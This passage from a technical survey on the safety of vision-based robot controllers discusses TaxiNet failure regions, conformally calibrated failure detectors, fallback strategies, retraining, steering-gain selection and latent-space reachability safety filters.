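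Ruchkin (2024), from the same laboratory, describes a similar margin for a method whose proof needs no images. The method replaces the image-based controller with 4 to 10 simple controllers that read the state directly, and enlarges their reachable sets to allow for how they differ from the original. Like the conformal error limits in the previous section, both margins hold only with a stated probability and for starting states like the recorded ones.

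A proof for every starting state would need a bound on the surrogate's error at every state. The verifier could then add that much noise to each generated image, and the enlarged set would contain the real image. No method yet provides such a bound for a real camera, and for TaxiNet it would have to be below the 0.028 from the stress test.

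## Can a robot recognise a failure region while it is operating?

A robot in operation cannot look up whether it is inside a computed failure region, because the lookup needs its true state. A taxiing aircraft has only the network's estimate of that state, which may be wrong. In the earlier example of an aircraft 8 m off centre with a reading 8 m too low, the lookup would use a position on the centreline, which is safe. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained a second network to recognise failing states directly from the camera image. In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues added a statistical guarantee to this detector.

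### Turning tubes into labels

Most of the work takes place before the aircraft moves. Gupta and colleagues computed their 12 grid tubes for an 8-second horizon, drew 20,000 random states for each of the 12 conditions and rendered an image from each state. A program labelled an image as a failure if its state lay inside the tube and as safe otherwise, so nobody had to label the 240,000 images by hand. These labels reflect the outcome of the whole closed loop, unlike labels based on prediction error or ensemble disagreement, which misjudged many states in the earlier comparison.

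The team then trained EfficientNet-B0, a general-purpose image classifier, to output the probability that an image comes from a failing state. Training took about an hour on one graphics card. In operation, the classifier receives only the current image, and a fallback controller takes over when the classifier flags the image.

The training images showed three airports at 9 am and 9 pm. Gupta and colleagues tested the detector on images from 5 pm at these airports and two new ones, San Francisco and Newark. They measured recall, the share of failure images that the detector flags, and accuracy, the share of all images that it classifies correctly. Across the ten combinations of airport and cloud cover, recall ranged from 90.3% to 97.4% and accuracy from 89.7% to 98.2%.

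The 2024 version took its labels from neural tubes with a 10-second horizon. Average recall before calibration rose from 93.5% to 98.0%. Neither paper explains the gain. The team trained the second detector for longer, and neural tubes may also have smoother boundaries that are easier to learn.

### Choosing a threshold that guarantees recall

The classifier gives the remaining 2% of failure images a low probability of failure. Lowering the threshold catches more of them but also causes more false alarms. Chakraborty and colleagues chose the threshold using class-conditional conformal prediction, which calibrates the detector on failure images alone.

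Let σ(I) be the classifier's output for an image I, between 0 and 1. For a failure image, the score

s = 1 − σ(I)

measures how badly the classifier underrates the danger. Take n failure images that played no part in training, sort their scores, and let q̂ be the k-th smallest, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

The detector flags any image with σ(I) ≥ 1 − q̂.

To see why this works, suppose we add one new failure image to the n old ones. If the images are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely, the new image's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The detector flags the new image whenever its score is among the k smallest, which happens with probability at least k/(n + 1), and this is at least 1 − α. Because the argument involves only failure images, the probability of flagging the new image is the detector's recall.

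Suppose we have 19 failure images, and the three lowest classifier outputs among them are 0.02, 0.15 and 0.31.

| Target recall | k | The detector flags |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 | outputs of 0.15 or more |
| 95% | 19 | outputs of 0.02 or more |
| 98% | 20 | every image |

Guaranteeing 98% recall would require a 20th score, but there are only 19, so the rule must flag everything. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) develops this kind of guarantee for driver warnings and robot grasping. It proves that any rule based only on the order of the scores must raise false alarms for at least 1 − (n + 1)α of the safe cases. With 19 failure images and α = 2%, that is 60%. A useful detector therefore needs roughly 1/α failure images, or about 200 for a recall of 99.5%.

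The guarantee is also an average over all possible calibration sets. In the 90% example, if the images are independent, about one calibration set in twelve gives a detector whose true recall is below 80%. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) makes this objection to conformal methods in general. More data largely removes the problem. If we set the threshold at the lowest output among the failure images, 199 such images give a recall of 99.5% on average, and 919 give a recall of at least 99.5% with 99% confidence.

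Chakraborty and colleagues used 40,000 calibration images, so chance variation between calibration sets should hardly matter. For a target of 99.5%, they found q̂ = 0.981, so the detector flags every image with an output of 0.019 or more. The usual threshold of 0.5 would have supported a guarantee of only 98.25%.

### The test on evening images

The table shows results for the evening, which was not in the training or calibration data. Each entry gives the percentage at a threshold of 0.5, then at the calibrated threshold of 0.019.

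| Runway | Recall, clear sky | Recall, overcast | Accuracy, clear sky | Accuracy, overcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant County | 98.8 → 99.5 | 96.5 → 98.3 | 95.3 → 90.5 | 96.9 → 94.8 |
| Atlanta | 99.4 → 99.9 | 99.2 → 99.8 | 97.5 → 94.3 | 98.8 → 97.9 |
| Eielson, Alaska | 98.1 → 99.2 | 97.7 → 98.7 | 99.1 → 98.8 | 99.0 → 98.9 |
| Newark (new) | 95.3 → 98.1 | 96.7 → 98.8 | 94.9 → 89.0 | 95.0 → 91.1 |
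| San Francisco (new) | 99.4 → 99.9 | 99.7 → 99.9 | 84.8 → 72.3 | 82.1 → 70.1 |

Calibration raised average recall from 98.0% to 99.2% and lowered average accuracy from 94.3% to 89.8%. Recall fell below the 99.5% target in five of the ten conditions, including three on runways in the detector's training data.

The detector has its highest recall and lowest accuracy at San Francisco. It misses almost nothing there, so nearly all its errors are false alarms, which make up more than a quarter of the images from that runway. A detector that flagged every image would have a recall of 100%, so a high recall means little unless the false-alarm rate is also acceptable, and the conformal guarantee does not limit that rate.

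### When the guarantee applies

The shortfall does not contradict the proof, because evening images are not exchangeable with morning and night ones. Chakraborty and colleagues repeated the calibration with some images from the test conditions added. Average recall then reached 99.5%, although recall stayed below that figure in four of the ten conditions, and accuracy fell to 87.3%. But the added images need labels, which require a tube for the new runway, and an aircraft arriving at an unfamiliar airport would not have one.

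Even on a familiar runway, the failure images in the calibration set differ from those an aircraft would encounter. The calibration states are spread evenly over the state space. An aircraft that starts in a safe state and later enters the tube must cross the tube's edge, so images from near the edge may be more common in operation than in the calibration set.

The guarantee also applies to single images, not to whole runs. At 25 images per second, an independent 1% chance of a false alarm per safe image would affect 92% of safe 10-second runs. If the false alarms came in clusters, they would affect far fewer runs. Misses can cluster too, as in the earlier braking example, so their rate per run is just as hard to work out from their rate per image. A correct flag may also come too late, because recall counts it fully even if the image was taken just before the aircraft crosses the edge.

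Luo and colleagues point out that correlated misses matter more to a fleet operator than to one driver, who will rarely face more than one collision. The same applies to a runway, where a detector that misses a misleading marking for one aircraft may miss it for every aircraft that passes.

One remedy is to calibrate with one number per run. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a simple version that takes the highest warning score in each successful run and sets the threshold from these maxima. This limits the probability that a new successful run triggers any false alarm. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) and *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) also calibrate on whole runs, though the latter states that its guarantee does not strictly hold once hardware wear, sensor drift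 or a changed environment shifts the data. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) treats its error rate as approximate because it omits the small-sample correction, the "+1" in the formula for k.

These four methods calibrate on successful runs, so they limit false alarms but not misses. A simulator can supply plenty of failed runs, which makes it possible to guarantee a limit on misses instead. For each failed run, we could take the detector's highest output up to the last moment when the fallback could still have prevented the failure, and set the threshold from those values. This would limit the fraction of failed runs in which the warning comes too late or not at all. Chakraborty and colleagues do not calibrate their detector this way.

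Farid and colleagues do bound misses over whole runs. They count a miss only if a run fails without a single earlier warning, and they train the predictor to minimise an upper limit on its error in new environments:

average training error + √[ (D + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N) ].

Here N is the number of training environments, D measures how far training has moved the predictor from its starting point, and the limit holds with probability 1 − δ. They applied the method to a drone avoiding obstacles and a robot arm grasping objects, and report limits close to the measured error rates. But the second term shrinks slowly as N grows. Even with D = 0, 10,000 environments and δ = 1%, it adds 2.2 percentage points, over four times the miss rate that Chakraborty and colleagues aim for.

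### Errors in the labels and at the edge

The labels come from a computed tube rather than observed failures. If the tube omits a failing state, its image is labelled safe in training, calibration and testing, so the reported recall does not account for the error. For example, if the tube omits 1% of the failing states and the detector has learned to treat them as safe, a recall of 99.5% against the tube would be about 98.5% against real failures. The labels also omit failures beyond the time horizon, such as an aircraft that would leave the runway after 12 seconds.

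The detector's errors cluster around the tube's edge. Chakraborty and colleagues show two almost identical images, one from a state inside the tube and one from a state outside, both of which the detector misclassified. A classifier's output has to change at this edge even if the value function V changes by only a few centimetres across it. Where the change is that small, the aircraft barely leaves the runway in a miss and barely stays on it in a false alarm. Near a misleading marking, however, V can change abruptly, so a miss at the edge may be serious.

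The second group of errors comes from features missing from the training data. On one test runway, yellow lines cause TaxiNet to make errors. None of the training runways had such lines, and the detector predicted these failures poorly. A detector trained on known failures thus offers the least protection against new kinds of failure.

### What to do after a warning

Chakraborty and colleagues tested two fallbacks. The first assumes the aircraft has another position sensor, such as GPS. When the detector fires, the steering rule uses this sensor's position and heading in place of the network's estimates. In the simulation, the sensor readings were the true values plus random noise, with a standard deviation of 1 m for position and 1° for heading. The failure region became much smaller, but the paper gives no number for the reduction.

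This result mainly shows the value of a good sensor. If the aircraft always had such readings, it would hardly need the camera. The simulated noise is also easy to handle because it changes with every reading and largely averages out, but GPS errors can persist for minutes. By the formula in the section on worst-case errors, constant errors of 1 m and 1° that push the steering the same way would leave the aircraft 1.6 m off centre, which is safe by the runway-edge standard but just outside Boeing's 1.5 m limit.

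The second fallback slows the aircraft by 0.01 m/s for every flagged image. In the 2024 study, it reduced the failure region from 25.75% to 14.83% of the state space, a cut of 42%. The first version of the detector, with the same fallback, reduced it to 18.24%. The study sampled positions up to 15 m from the centreline. A third of that range is off the runway, which is more than 25.75%, so the percentages must refer to a narrower range that the paper does not state. With the detector running, the system processed 25 images per second instead of 33, so the detector adds about 10 milliseconds per image.

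By our calculation, this fallback would help a real aircraft much less. At 25 flagged images per second, the speed drops by 0.25 m/s every second, so stopping from 5 m/s takes 20 seconds and 50 m. In the model that Katz and colleagues use, the turning rate is proportional to speed, so with the same steering angles a slower aircraft follows the same path but takes longer. Every failure in a 10-second tube happens within the first 50 m of the path, so the aircraft would still reach the runway edge before stopping. The fallback could remove a failure from the tube only by delaying it past the 10 seconds.

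Chakraborty and colleagues' equations keep the turning rate independent of speed, so in their simulation a slower aircraft also turns more tightly. This can prevent some failures, but it has little effect on quick ones. In the earlier example, where the aircraft starts 9.5 m off centre and heads 12° outward with perfect perception, slowing down at every image would reduce the peak offset of 10.08 m by only about 1 cm. The reported reduction probably comes mostly from failures that take many seconds to develop. The paper does not explain how the tube accounts for the changing speed, which would normally be a fourth state variable.

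Firmer braking, at 2 m/s², would be more useful because the aircraft would stop within 6.25 m. If it is heading 10° outward, it moves 1.1 m sideways while stopping, so a warning comes in time if the aircraft is still more than 1.1 m from the edge.

Stopping can cause problems that the size of the failure region does not measure. If an aircraft stops in front of a misleading marking, its camera keeps capturing the same image, so the detector keeps flagging it and the aircraft never moves again. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes a sequence of fallbacks for such cases. The robot first stops, then backs up to the last state from which it had a safe command, then searches for a new plan, and finally asks for a human operator. The paper argues that researchers should report how often a robot uses its fallbacks as well as how often it collides, since a robot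 that constantly stops is safe but useless. Neither taxiing study reports how often its fallback interrupts safe runs.

Stopping is not always safe either. In their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues note that emergency braking can be dangerous on a motorway and that handing over to a human can be hazardous when a fast reaction is needed. A fallback may also fail after a correct warning. In the driving simulations of *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the fallback had already started in all 30 failures examined but was not enough to rescue the mission.

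### Predicting the chance of staying safe

A detector can also learn from recorded runs, without a tube or equations of motion. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) predict the probability that a robot will be safe a given number of frames from now. They use a short series of recent images, which shows speed and direction of motion as well as position. The taxiing detector uses a single image, which does not show speed, and this becomes a weakness once the fallback starts to slow the aircraft.

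Mao and colleagues compare two designs. One network maps the images directly to a probability. The other compresses each image into a short list of numbers, forecasts how they will change, and classifies the forecast as safe or unsafe. They tested both designs on a simulated racing car, a simulated cart balancing a pole, and small physical cars called Donkey Cars. The second design usually performed better over long horizons. On the racing car, its best version wrongly predicted safety in 18% of unsafe cases at 60 frames ahead and 36% at 180 frames. (The paper calls these errors false positives because it treats "safe" as the positive answer.) These rates are much higher than the taxiing detector's, but the tasks differ, and Mao and colleagues did not choose a threshold to keep misses rare.

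They conclude that a probability is a better output than a yes or no when the future is so uncertain. The probability must be calibrated, meaning that when the predicted chance of staying safe is 80%, the robot stays safe about 80% of the time. Raw network outputs are often poorly calibrated. For one network predicting the pole 20 steps ahead, the average gap between predicted and actual rates was 40 percentage points. Adjusting the outputs on held-out data reduced the gap to 0.3 points.

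Conformal prediction then puts an interval around each probability. The method sorts held-out predictions into bins of equal size and draws many random samples from each bin. For each sample, it measures the gap between the average prediction and the share of cases that turned out safe. The bin's margin, c, is a high quantile of these gaps (95% in the experiments), and the robot reports its prediction plus or minus c. The average margin for the racing car was 9.2 percentage points, which would turn a prediction of 80% into a range of about 71% to 89%. On test data, the margins covered the actual gaps 96% to 99% of the time.

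The interval describes a group of cases with similar predictions, not the individual case. If half the cases in a group are certain to stay safe and the other half have a 60% chance of staying safe, a prediction of 80% is calibrated for the group but wrong for every case in it. The formal definition also covers safety at only one future moment, so a car that leaves the track and returns before that moment counts as safe. A reachable set has the same limitation, which a tube avoids, as explained earlier.

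Forecast images tend to blur and drift, which can cause errors in the network that classifies them as safe or unsafe. Mao and colleagues therefore let this network adapt during operation. Their method makes several altered copies of each forecast image, for example by rotating or shifting it, and adjusts the network's weights so that its predictions for the copies become more confident and consistent. On 500 badly distorted racing images, the share of unsafe images that the network classified as safe fell from 53% to 7%, but on the pole task it fell only from 22% to 17%. The adaptation uses no labels, so it could also make the network more confident in a wrong prediction.

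Mao and colleagues' method needs many recorded failures, but not a simulator that can render any chosen state. Labelling more than 10,000 images for the Donkey Cars took 5 to 10 hours. The tube method labels images automatically, but only when the system's equations of motion and surroundings are available in simulation.

### Other kinds of monitor

Ferreira and colleagues group monitors by whether they examine the perception network's input, its internal activity, its output, or other sensors. The taxiing detector examines only the input. Many input monitors look for unusual images, but Ferreira and colleagues argue that an unusual image may be harmless and a familiar one may still produce an error. They also suggest using knowledge of the whole system to identify where perception errors are dangerous. Tube labels contain this knowledge. However, retraining TaxiNet makes both the tube and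 the detector out of date.

A tube-labelled detector also gives no reason for its warning. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) describes a program that looks for the cause by checking the parts of a perception system against each other. If the obstacles found by a car's camera disagree with those found by its laser scanner, the program looks for the smallest set of faults that would explain all the test results. It usually takes less than 5 milliseconds, and in simulated driving it gave enough notice to stop the car before an accident. How well it can identify faults depends on how much redundancy the system has, so it would probably be of little use on an aircraft that steers by one camera. It also reports faults in perception whether or not they would lead to a crash.

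*Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* evaluates a monitor over a whole run. It models TaxiNet as a chain of random steps, with and without the monitor, which checks the network's internal activity. If the check fails several times in a row, the aircraft aborts. A program then calculates the probabilities of failure and of aborting, so an engineer can weigh the added safety against the lost availability.

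The taxiing detector's labels apply only if TaxiNet stays in control, so they cannot show whether a different command would be safer. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines a detector of visible failures with a network that predicts the consequences of the robot's proposed action, so the monitor can assess the risk before the robot moves.

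## How are failure regions used to improve a controller?

Engineers can use failure regions before deployment to improve a controller by retraining its network on images that lead to failure, adjusting the steering rule, or making verification part of the training. A fallback, by contrast, takes over when the controller is about to fail but leaves it unchanged.

### Retraining TaxiNet on its failures

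Chakraborty and colleagues collected images from TaxiNet's failure region at Grant County, for clear mornings and clear nights. They labelled each image with the aircraft's true position and heading from the simulator, and added the images to the public dataset used to train the original network. They then trained the existing network further with the same settings and did not change the steering rule.

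The failure region only determines which images to add, and the network still estimates position and heading. If a run starts in the failure region, every state it passes through before failing is also in the region, so the added images include misleading views that appear late in a run. They also include images from states where better perception can't help. We estimate that about 5% of starts on the runway with headings up to 30° fail even with perfect perception.

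One round of retraining reduced the volume of the failure region by 20%. The network's prediction error fell by 10% over 125 random trajectories on the Atlanta runway, which supplied none of the added images.

There were too few failure images to influence the network during retraining, so the team repeated them in the training data. But giving failures too much weight can make a network worse at what it already does well, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The retrained controller does worse than the original from some starting states at Atlanta. It also still fails where another runway merges from the right, a feature absent from the added images.

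The study does not include a network retrained on the same number of randomly chosen images, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from using the failure region. That matters because in the Berkeley team's redesign of TaxiNet, general images helped more than images of known failures. Zhang (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision*, reports a similar comparison for a simulated robot arm. The arm succeeded in 88 of 100 test scenes after training on corrections of its own failures, and in 78 after the same amount of extra training on the original data. With only 100 scenes, part of that gap could be due to chance.

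### Why the tube must be recomputed

All of a network's outputs depend on the same weights, so retraining can change the command at any state, including states far from those in the added images. The value function at a starting state depends on every command along the run, so the tube computed before retraining applies only to the old controller.

Fixing one failure can also expose another. An aircraft that no longer leaves the runway at one misleading marking may reach a second one 30 m further on. *AeroRSI* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in simulated drones that follow written instructions using camera images. The drone's network was retrained three times, each time on corrections of its latest failures. Its success rate rose from 46.4% to 57.6%, then 66.0%, then 67.5%, though the last gain is within the noise of the test.

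On routes where the drone failed both before and after the first round, the two failure points were typically 40 m apart, compared with 13 m when the same network flew a route twice. The old corrections mostly still worked, but they no longer covered the places where the drone was failing. Training again on the first round's corrections gave a success rate of 60.3%, compared with 66.0% for newly collected corrections. TaxiNet's labels never go out of date either, because they are true positions, but the choice of images does.

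Training can also change the kind of failure. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) describes a robot policy trained with one camera image blacked out in 20% of its examples. This made the robot much more successful when a camera failed, but it made some kinds of physical failure worse.

An engineer can recompute TaxiNet's tube from the stored images. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that repeated rounds could produce a highly robust controller, but they ran only one.

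A more cautious approach changes the controller only where it fails. The method in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* starts from a failed safety proof and works backward to a step where a different command would still avoid the danger. It then changes the command for that small cell of states and repeats the proof. One simulated car had no failures in 1,000 random runs, but its controller could not be proved safe. Changing the commands in 39 cells made the proof succeed, and the repair took 42 seconds. These controllers read the state directly, but TaxiNet has only an estimate of it, so a patch for particular positions would not take effect when the estimate is wrong.

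### Choosing the steering gains

The steering rule can be improved without changing the network. Lin and colleagues vary its two gains, the multipliers for position and heading. For each pair, they compute the value function under worst-case perception errors and evaluate it for an aircraft on the centreline pointing straight ahead. If the error limits cover 99.7% of the test errors, this starting state is unsafe with the original gains but safe with some other pairs. At 2 seconds or less per pair, checking 2,500 pairs would take less than an hour and a half.

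The paper highlights two unsafe designs, one with a high position gain and one with a high heading gain. We can reproduce both effects by assuming error limits of 6 m in position and 7° in heading. The table shows our estimates of how far the worst errors can push the aircraft from the centreline in 20 seconds.

| Gains | Furthest distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.1 m | Just leaves the runway |
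| Position gain 1.5 times as large | 9.4 m | Stays on the runway |
| Position gain 4 times as large | at least 10.2 m | Swings off the runway |
| Heading gain twice as large | 11.1 m | Drifts off the runway |

For any pair of gains, the earlier formula puts an aircraft with constant errors at

ē_p + (heading gain / position gain) · ē_θ

metres from the centreline. For the original gains this is 6 + 0.59 × 7 = 10.1 m. A moderately higher position gain reduces the effect of the heading error and keeps the aircraft on the runway.

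If the position gain is too high, the aircraft over-corrects. It first swings 8.6 m to one side. If the errors then change sign, it turns back so sharply that it crosses the opposite edge.

The design with a high heading gain relies too much on the heading estimate. If that estimate is 7° off, the aircraft appears aligned with the runway while drifting outward. The position term is too weak to stop the drift until the aircraft is 14.3 m from the centreline, well past the edge.

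Judging the gains by a single starting state can be misleading. If both gains are zero, the aircraft never steers, so from the centreline it rolls straight ahead and keeps the full 10 m margin. No design is safer by this measure, yet the aircraft would leave the runway from almost any starting state where it points outward. Lin and colleagues also suggest maximising the volume of the safe set, which would penalise such a design. An engineer would still need to check separately how well the aircraft follows the centreline.

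### How long a rover can drive in the dark

Lin and colleagues use the same computation to decide when their simulated Moon rover should switch on its headlights, which reset its growing position error but use a lot of energy.

The first stage of the calculation computes the tube for a rover with perfect perception, which contains the states from which it would crash even with its lights on. The second stage treats this tube as the failure set and finds the earliest time when the growing errors could push the rover into it. That time is how long the rover can safely drive in the dark from a given state.

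With the tube as the failure set, the rover's lights come on while the controller can still steer clear of obstacles. If the failure set were only the obstacles, the rover could wait too long and switch on its lights just before a collision it can no longer avoid.

The rover can look up its time limit reliably because its position error is zero when the lights are on. If the limit is 3 seconds, each position coordinate can be off by up to 30 cm by the time it runs out. In simulated runs from starts that had previously led to collisions, the rover stayed safe and used its lights only when needed. The lights came on slightly earlier with the neural-network controller than with the planner it imitates.

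The guarantee depends on the lights removing the error completely. If they left an error of 10 cm, the first tube would have to allow for it, and the safe driving times would be shorter.

### Training with verification in the loop

Retraining and gain selection both check the controller after each change. In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead include the result of the check in the network's training objective.

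The first step is to train a camera surrogate that generates 8 × 16 greyscale images from the vehicle's state and ten latent variables, which represent differences in lighting, road texture and surroundings. An ordinary controller is also trained to imitate a hand-tuned one, and this "anchor" controller is the starting point for the safety training.

For a given starting state, α,β-CROWN then computes bounds on how far the vehicle could move to either side over K steps, for every permitted value of the latent variables. These bounds are differentiable, meaning that a program can calculate how a small change in the network's weights would affect them. Training can therefore adjust the weights to tighten the bounds. The loss for each starting state is

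λ₁ · (difference from the anchor)² + λ₂ · (|upper bound| + |lower bound|)/(K − 1).

The first term preserves the anchor's driving performance, and the second favours controllers that provably stay near the centre. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between them.

Two further steps help training. The program keeps a list of the starting states with the worst bounds and uses them more often. It also starts with a short horizon and gradually lengthens it. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) uses a similar schedule and explains that an untrained network can produce reachable sets so large over long horizons that training becomes unstable.

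### What is proved and what is only probable

After training, Ma and colleagues draw 2,000 new starting states at random and try to prove each one safe. A successful proof covers K steps and every image the surrogate can generate. If n of N starts pass, then with confidence at least 1 − δ, the share of all starts that are safe is at least

n/N − √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) ).

The guarantee is "semi-probabilistic" because it covers all the generated images but only a random sample of starts. With 2,000 starts and 99% confidence, the square-root term is 3.6 percentage points, so the guaranteed share can't exceed 96.4% even if every start passes. The binomial test that Lin and Bansal use for neural tubes would guarantee 99.8% from the same result.

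Applying the guarantee to the real camera also requires assuming that every real image is within a distance ε of one the surrogate can generate. Ma and colleagues assume this but give no value for ε.

They tested the method on an aircraft in X-Plane, a simulated car in CARLA, and a 1:10 scale car in a model city. The aircraft task was taxiing, although the abstract describes it as landing. For each simulator, they trained a surrogate on 20,000 simulated images. For the physical car, they adapted the CARLA surrogate using only 400 hand-labelled photographs, so the assumption about real images is especially doubtful.

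In all three settings, the share of starts guaranteed to be safe was substantially higher than with three earlier methods for training safe controllers. In 100 ordinary runs per setting, the new controllers also followed the centreline about as well as the others. But the comparison of guarantees favours controllers that are easy to verify, because the other controllers may still be safe from starts where the proof fails.

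In *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of training a robot arm's controller with a penalty on the width of its computed range of commands. The arm's camera may shift by up to 1 mm and 1° along each axis. To avoid verifying a large image network, the researchers froze it, reduced its output to 32 numbers, and trained only the small network that turns those numbers into commands.

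For the resulting networks, the range was typically 16 times as wide as the largest change found by an attack, compared with more than 500 times for networks trained in other ways. The commands also became steadier. The limit on how much a camera shift changes them, with 99% probability, fell from 0.191 to 0.111. This limit does not show whether the arm will hit anything, because Huang and colleagues verify the commands, not the resulting motion.

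### What each method needs and guarantees

| Method | Simulator and data | Network | Guarantee afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on failures | A simulator and the original training data | Must be trainable | None without a new tube and a test of it |
| Choosing gains | Test images with known positions | Can stay fixed | Starts outside the new tube are safe if errors stay within the limits |
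| Training with verification | Thousands of images with known states | Must be trainable and small enough to verify | A minimum share of starts is safe for K steps if the surrogate covers the real images |

If a supplier won't let the engineer change the network, choosing gains is the only one of the three options available. It also leaves the network's error on any given image unchanged, so the measured error limits still apply. But it can't correct the network errors that a misleading marking causes, which retraining may do.

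Retraining changes the errors, so an engineer who uses both methods should retrain first, measure the errors again, and then choose the gains. The new gains change the commands at every state, so the engineer then has to recompute the failure region.

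## Can failure regions be found without a simulator or a known state?

Most of the methods described so far need a few numbers that describe the robot's situation, plus equations or a simulator to predict what happens next. Neither is available for many household tasks. For example, a robot that picks up an open bag of sweets should not spill them, but a few numbers can't describe the soft bag and loose sweets, and their motion is very hard to simulate. A spill is easy to recognise in a photograph, though, so Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, learn the state, the motion and the failure set from recorded camera images, then run reachability analysis on the learned model.

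### Reachability inside a learned model

The method starts by training a world model with two parts. An encoder compresses each camera image into a latent state z, a list of numbers that have no meaning individually. A transition model predicts the next latent state z′ from z and the robot's action a. This world model does not need the true state, unlike those that replace the camera in safety proofs.

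People then label the recorded images that show a failure, and a classifier ℓ(z) learns to give safe images a positive score and failures a negative one. The classifier replaces the signed distance l(x), but its output does not measure how close the robot is to a spill.

The last step is to learn a value function V(z). The latent state has 544 numbers in one simulated experiment and about 98,000 in the hardware tests, so a grid is out of the question. Nakamura and colleagues instead use reinforcement learning, in which a network improves by trial and error, here in runs that the world model generates. The update is

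V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) },

where the discount γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 1, this would be the earlier backward update with a choice of action and no final time, and it would have false solutions, such as the constant one in the DeepReach example. With γ below 1, each repetition shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ, so only one solution remains.

The discount also makes distant failures count for less. Suppose ℓ is +1 in safe states and −1 in failures, and a permanent failure is unavoidable n steps from now. Then V = 1 − 2γⁿ. For γ = 0.99 this is positive if n is 69 or more, so a robot that acts 15 times per second would seem safe until about 4.5 seconds before the failure.

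In operation, the filter predicts the result of each proposed action and allows the action if V(z′) is above a threshold. Otherwise it substitutes the action its safety policy rates as safest. The hardware tests used a threshold of 0.3, which in our example would make the filter intervene earlier, about 7 seconds before the failure.

V takes the maximum over actions, so it estimates where every controller would fail. One filter can therefore protect any controller, including a human operator, but it does not show where a particular controller would fail. An engineer could estimate a given controller's failure region by replacing the maximum with that controller's action. If the controller takes images as input, the world model would also have to generate images. Nakamura and colleagues do not try this.

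### From a simulated car to a bag of Skittles

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car that must avoid a round obstacle, because a grid-based method can solve this problem accurately. The value function learned from images was correct for 97.6% of states, compared with 98.0% for one learned from the true state. From 250 starts where a crash was avoidable, the image-based safety policy avoided it in 240 and the true-state policy in 246. When the recorded training runs contained no right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a crash.

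In the next test, a simulated robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them, though it could touch and tilt them. The filter reduced the share of runs with a toppled block from 36% to 20%, and the arm still finished the task in the remaining 80%. In one recorded failure, the classifier detected the fallen blocks at step 28, but V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

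For the hardware test, the team recorded 1,300 runs of an arm handling an open bag of Skittles: 1,000 with random movements, 150 safe grasps and 150 spills. They then trained a controller on demonstrations of lifting the bag by its closed end. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single Skittle. The filter did not change the result for a well-trained controller, which spilled one Skittle in 15 runs with or without it. The samples are small, but the drop from 11 runs with spills to 4 is unlikely to be due to chance.

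The same filter worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from stiffer bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to the Skittles bags, while the transition model mispredicted how they would move, so the filter may fail even when a scene looks familiar.

A new safety requirement normally needs a new value function. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tries to avoid this by training one filter that takes the requirement as written text. *CrossSafe* (2026) trains one filter on four different two-armed robots, and the filter also reduced collisions on a fifth. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) combines a camera and a laser scanner on a walking humanoid. In real-world tests,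 it reports a success rate of 80% and a collision rate of 10% with both sensors, better than with either alone.

### Predictions outside the training data

A world model can be badly wrong about situations that its training data do not cover. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a car's world model trained on runs that never entered one of two forbidden areas. When simulated actions steer the car into that area, the model's predicted images show the car jumping to a safe place elsewhere. A value function trained on such predictions treats the area as harmless.

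Their remedy is to count unreliable predictions as failures. Several networks learn to predict the next latent state, and a score u measures how much they disagree, beyond the random variation that each one expects. The classifier's output in the update then becomes

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where κ is a positive constant. This is negative if the failure is visible or if u exceeds the threshold ε. The score depends on the latent state and the action together, because a false prediction can look perfectly normal. On the car, a detector that examined only latent states led to a balanced accuracy of 77%, compared with 94% for the disagreement score.

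Seo and colleagues compared filters on 1,000 simulated attempts to pull the middle block out of a stack of three.

| Filter | Failed | Unfinished | Time steps filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Original latent filter | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Successful runs as the only training data | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| Disagreement beyond expected noise | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| All disagreement, including noise | 18% | 28% | 51% |

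Halving the failure rate required intervening in more than a third of the time steps. The threshold ε comes from conformal prediction on held-out recordings of familiar situations, so its guarantee limits false alarms but not missed hazards.

Disagreement is also an imperfect warning, as the TaxiNet ensemble showed. Cao and Bansal (2026) tested this in *When World Models Lie* with a car that moves 1.5 times as fast on a slippery patch missing from the training data. The disagreement score stayed low across the state space, and the earlier filters did not prevent the car from colliding.

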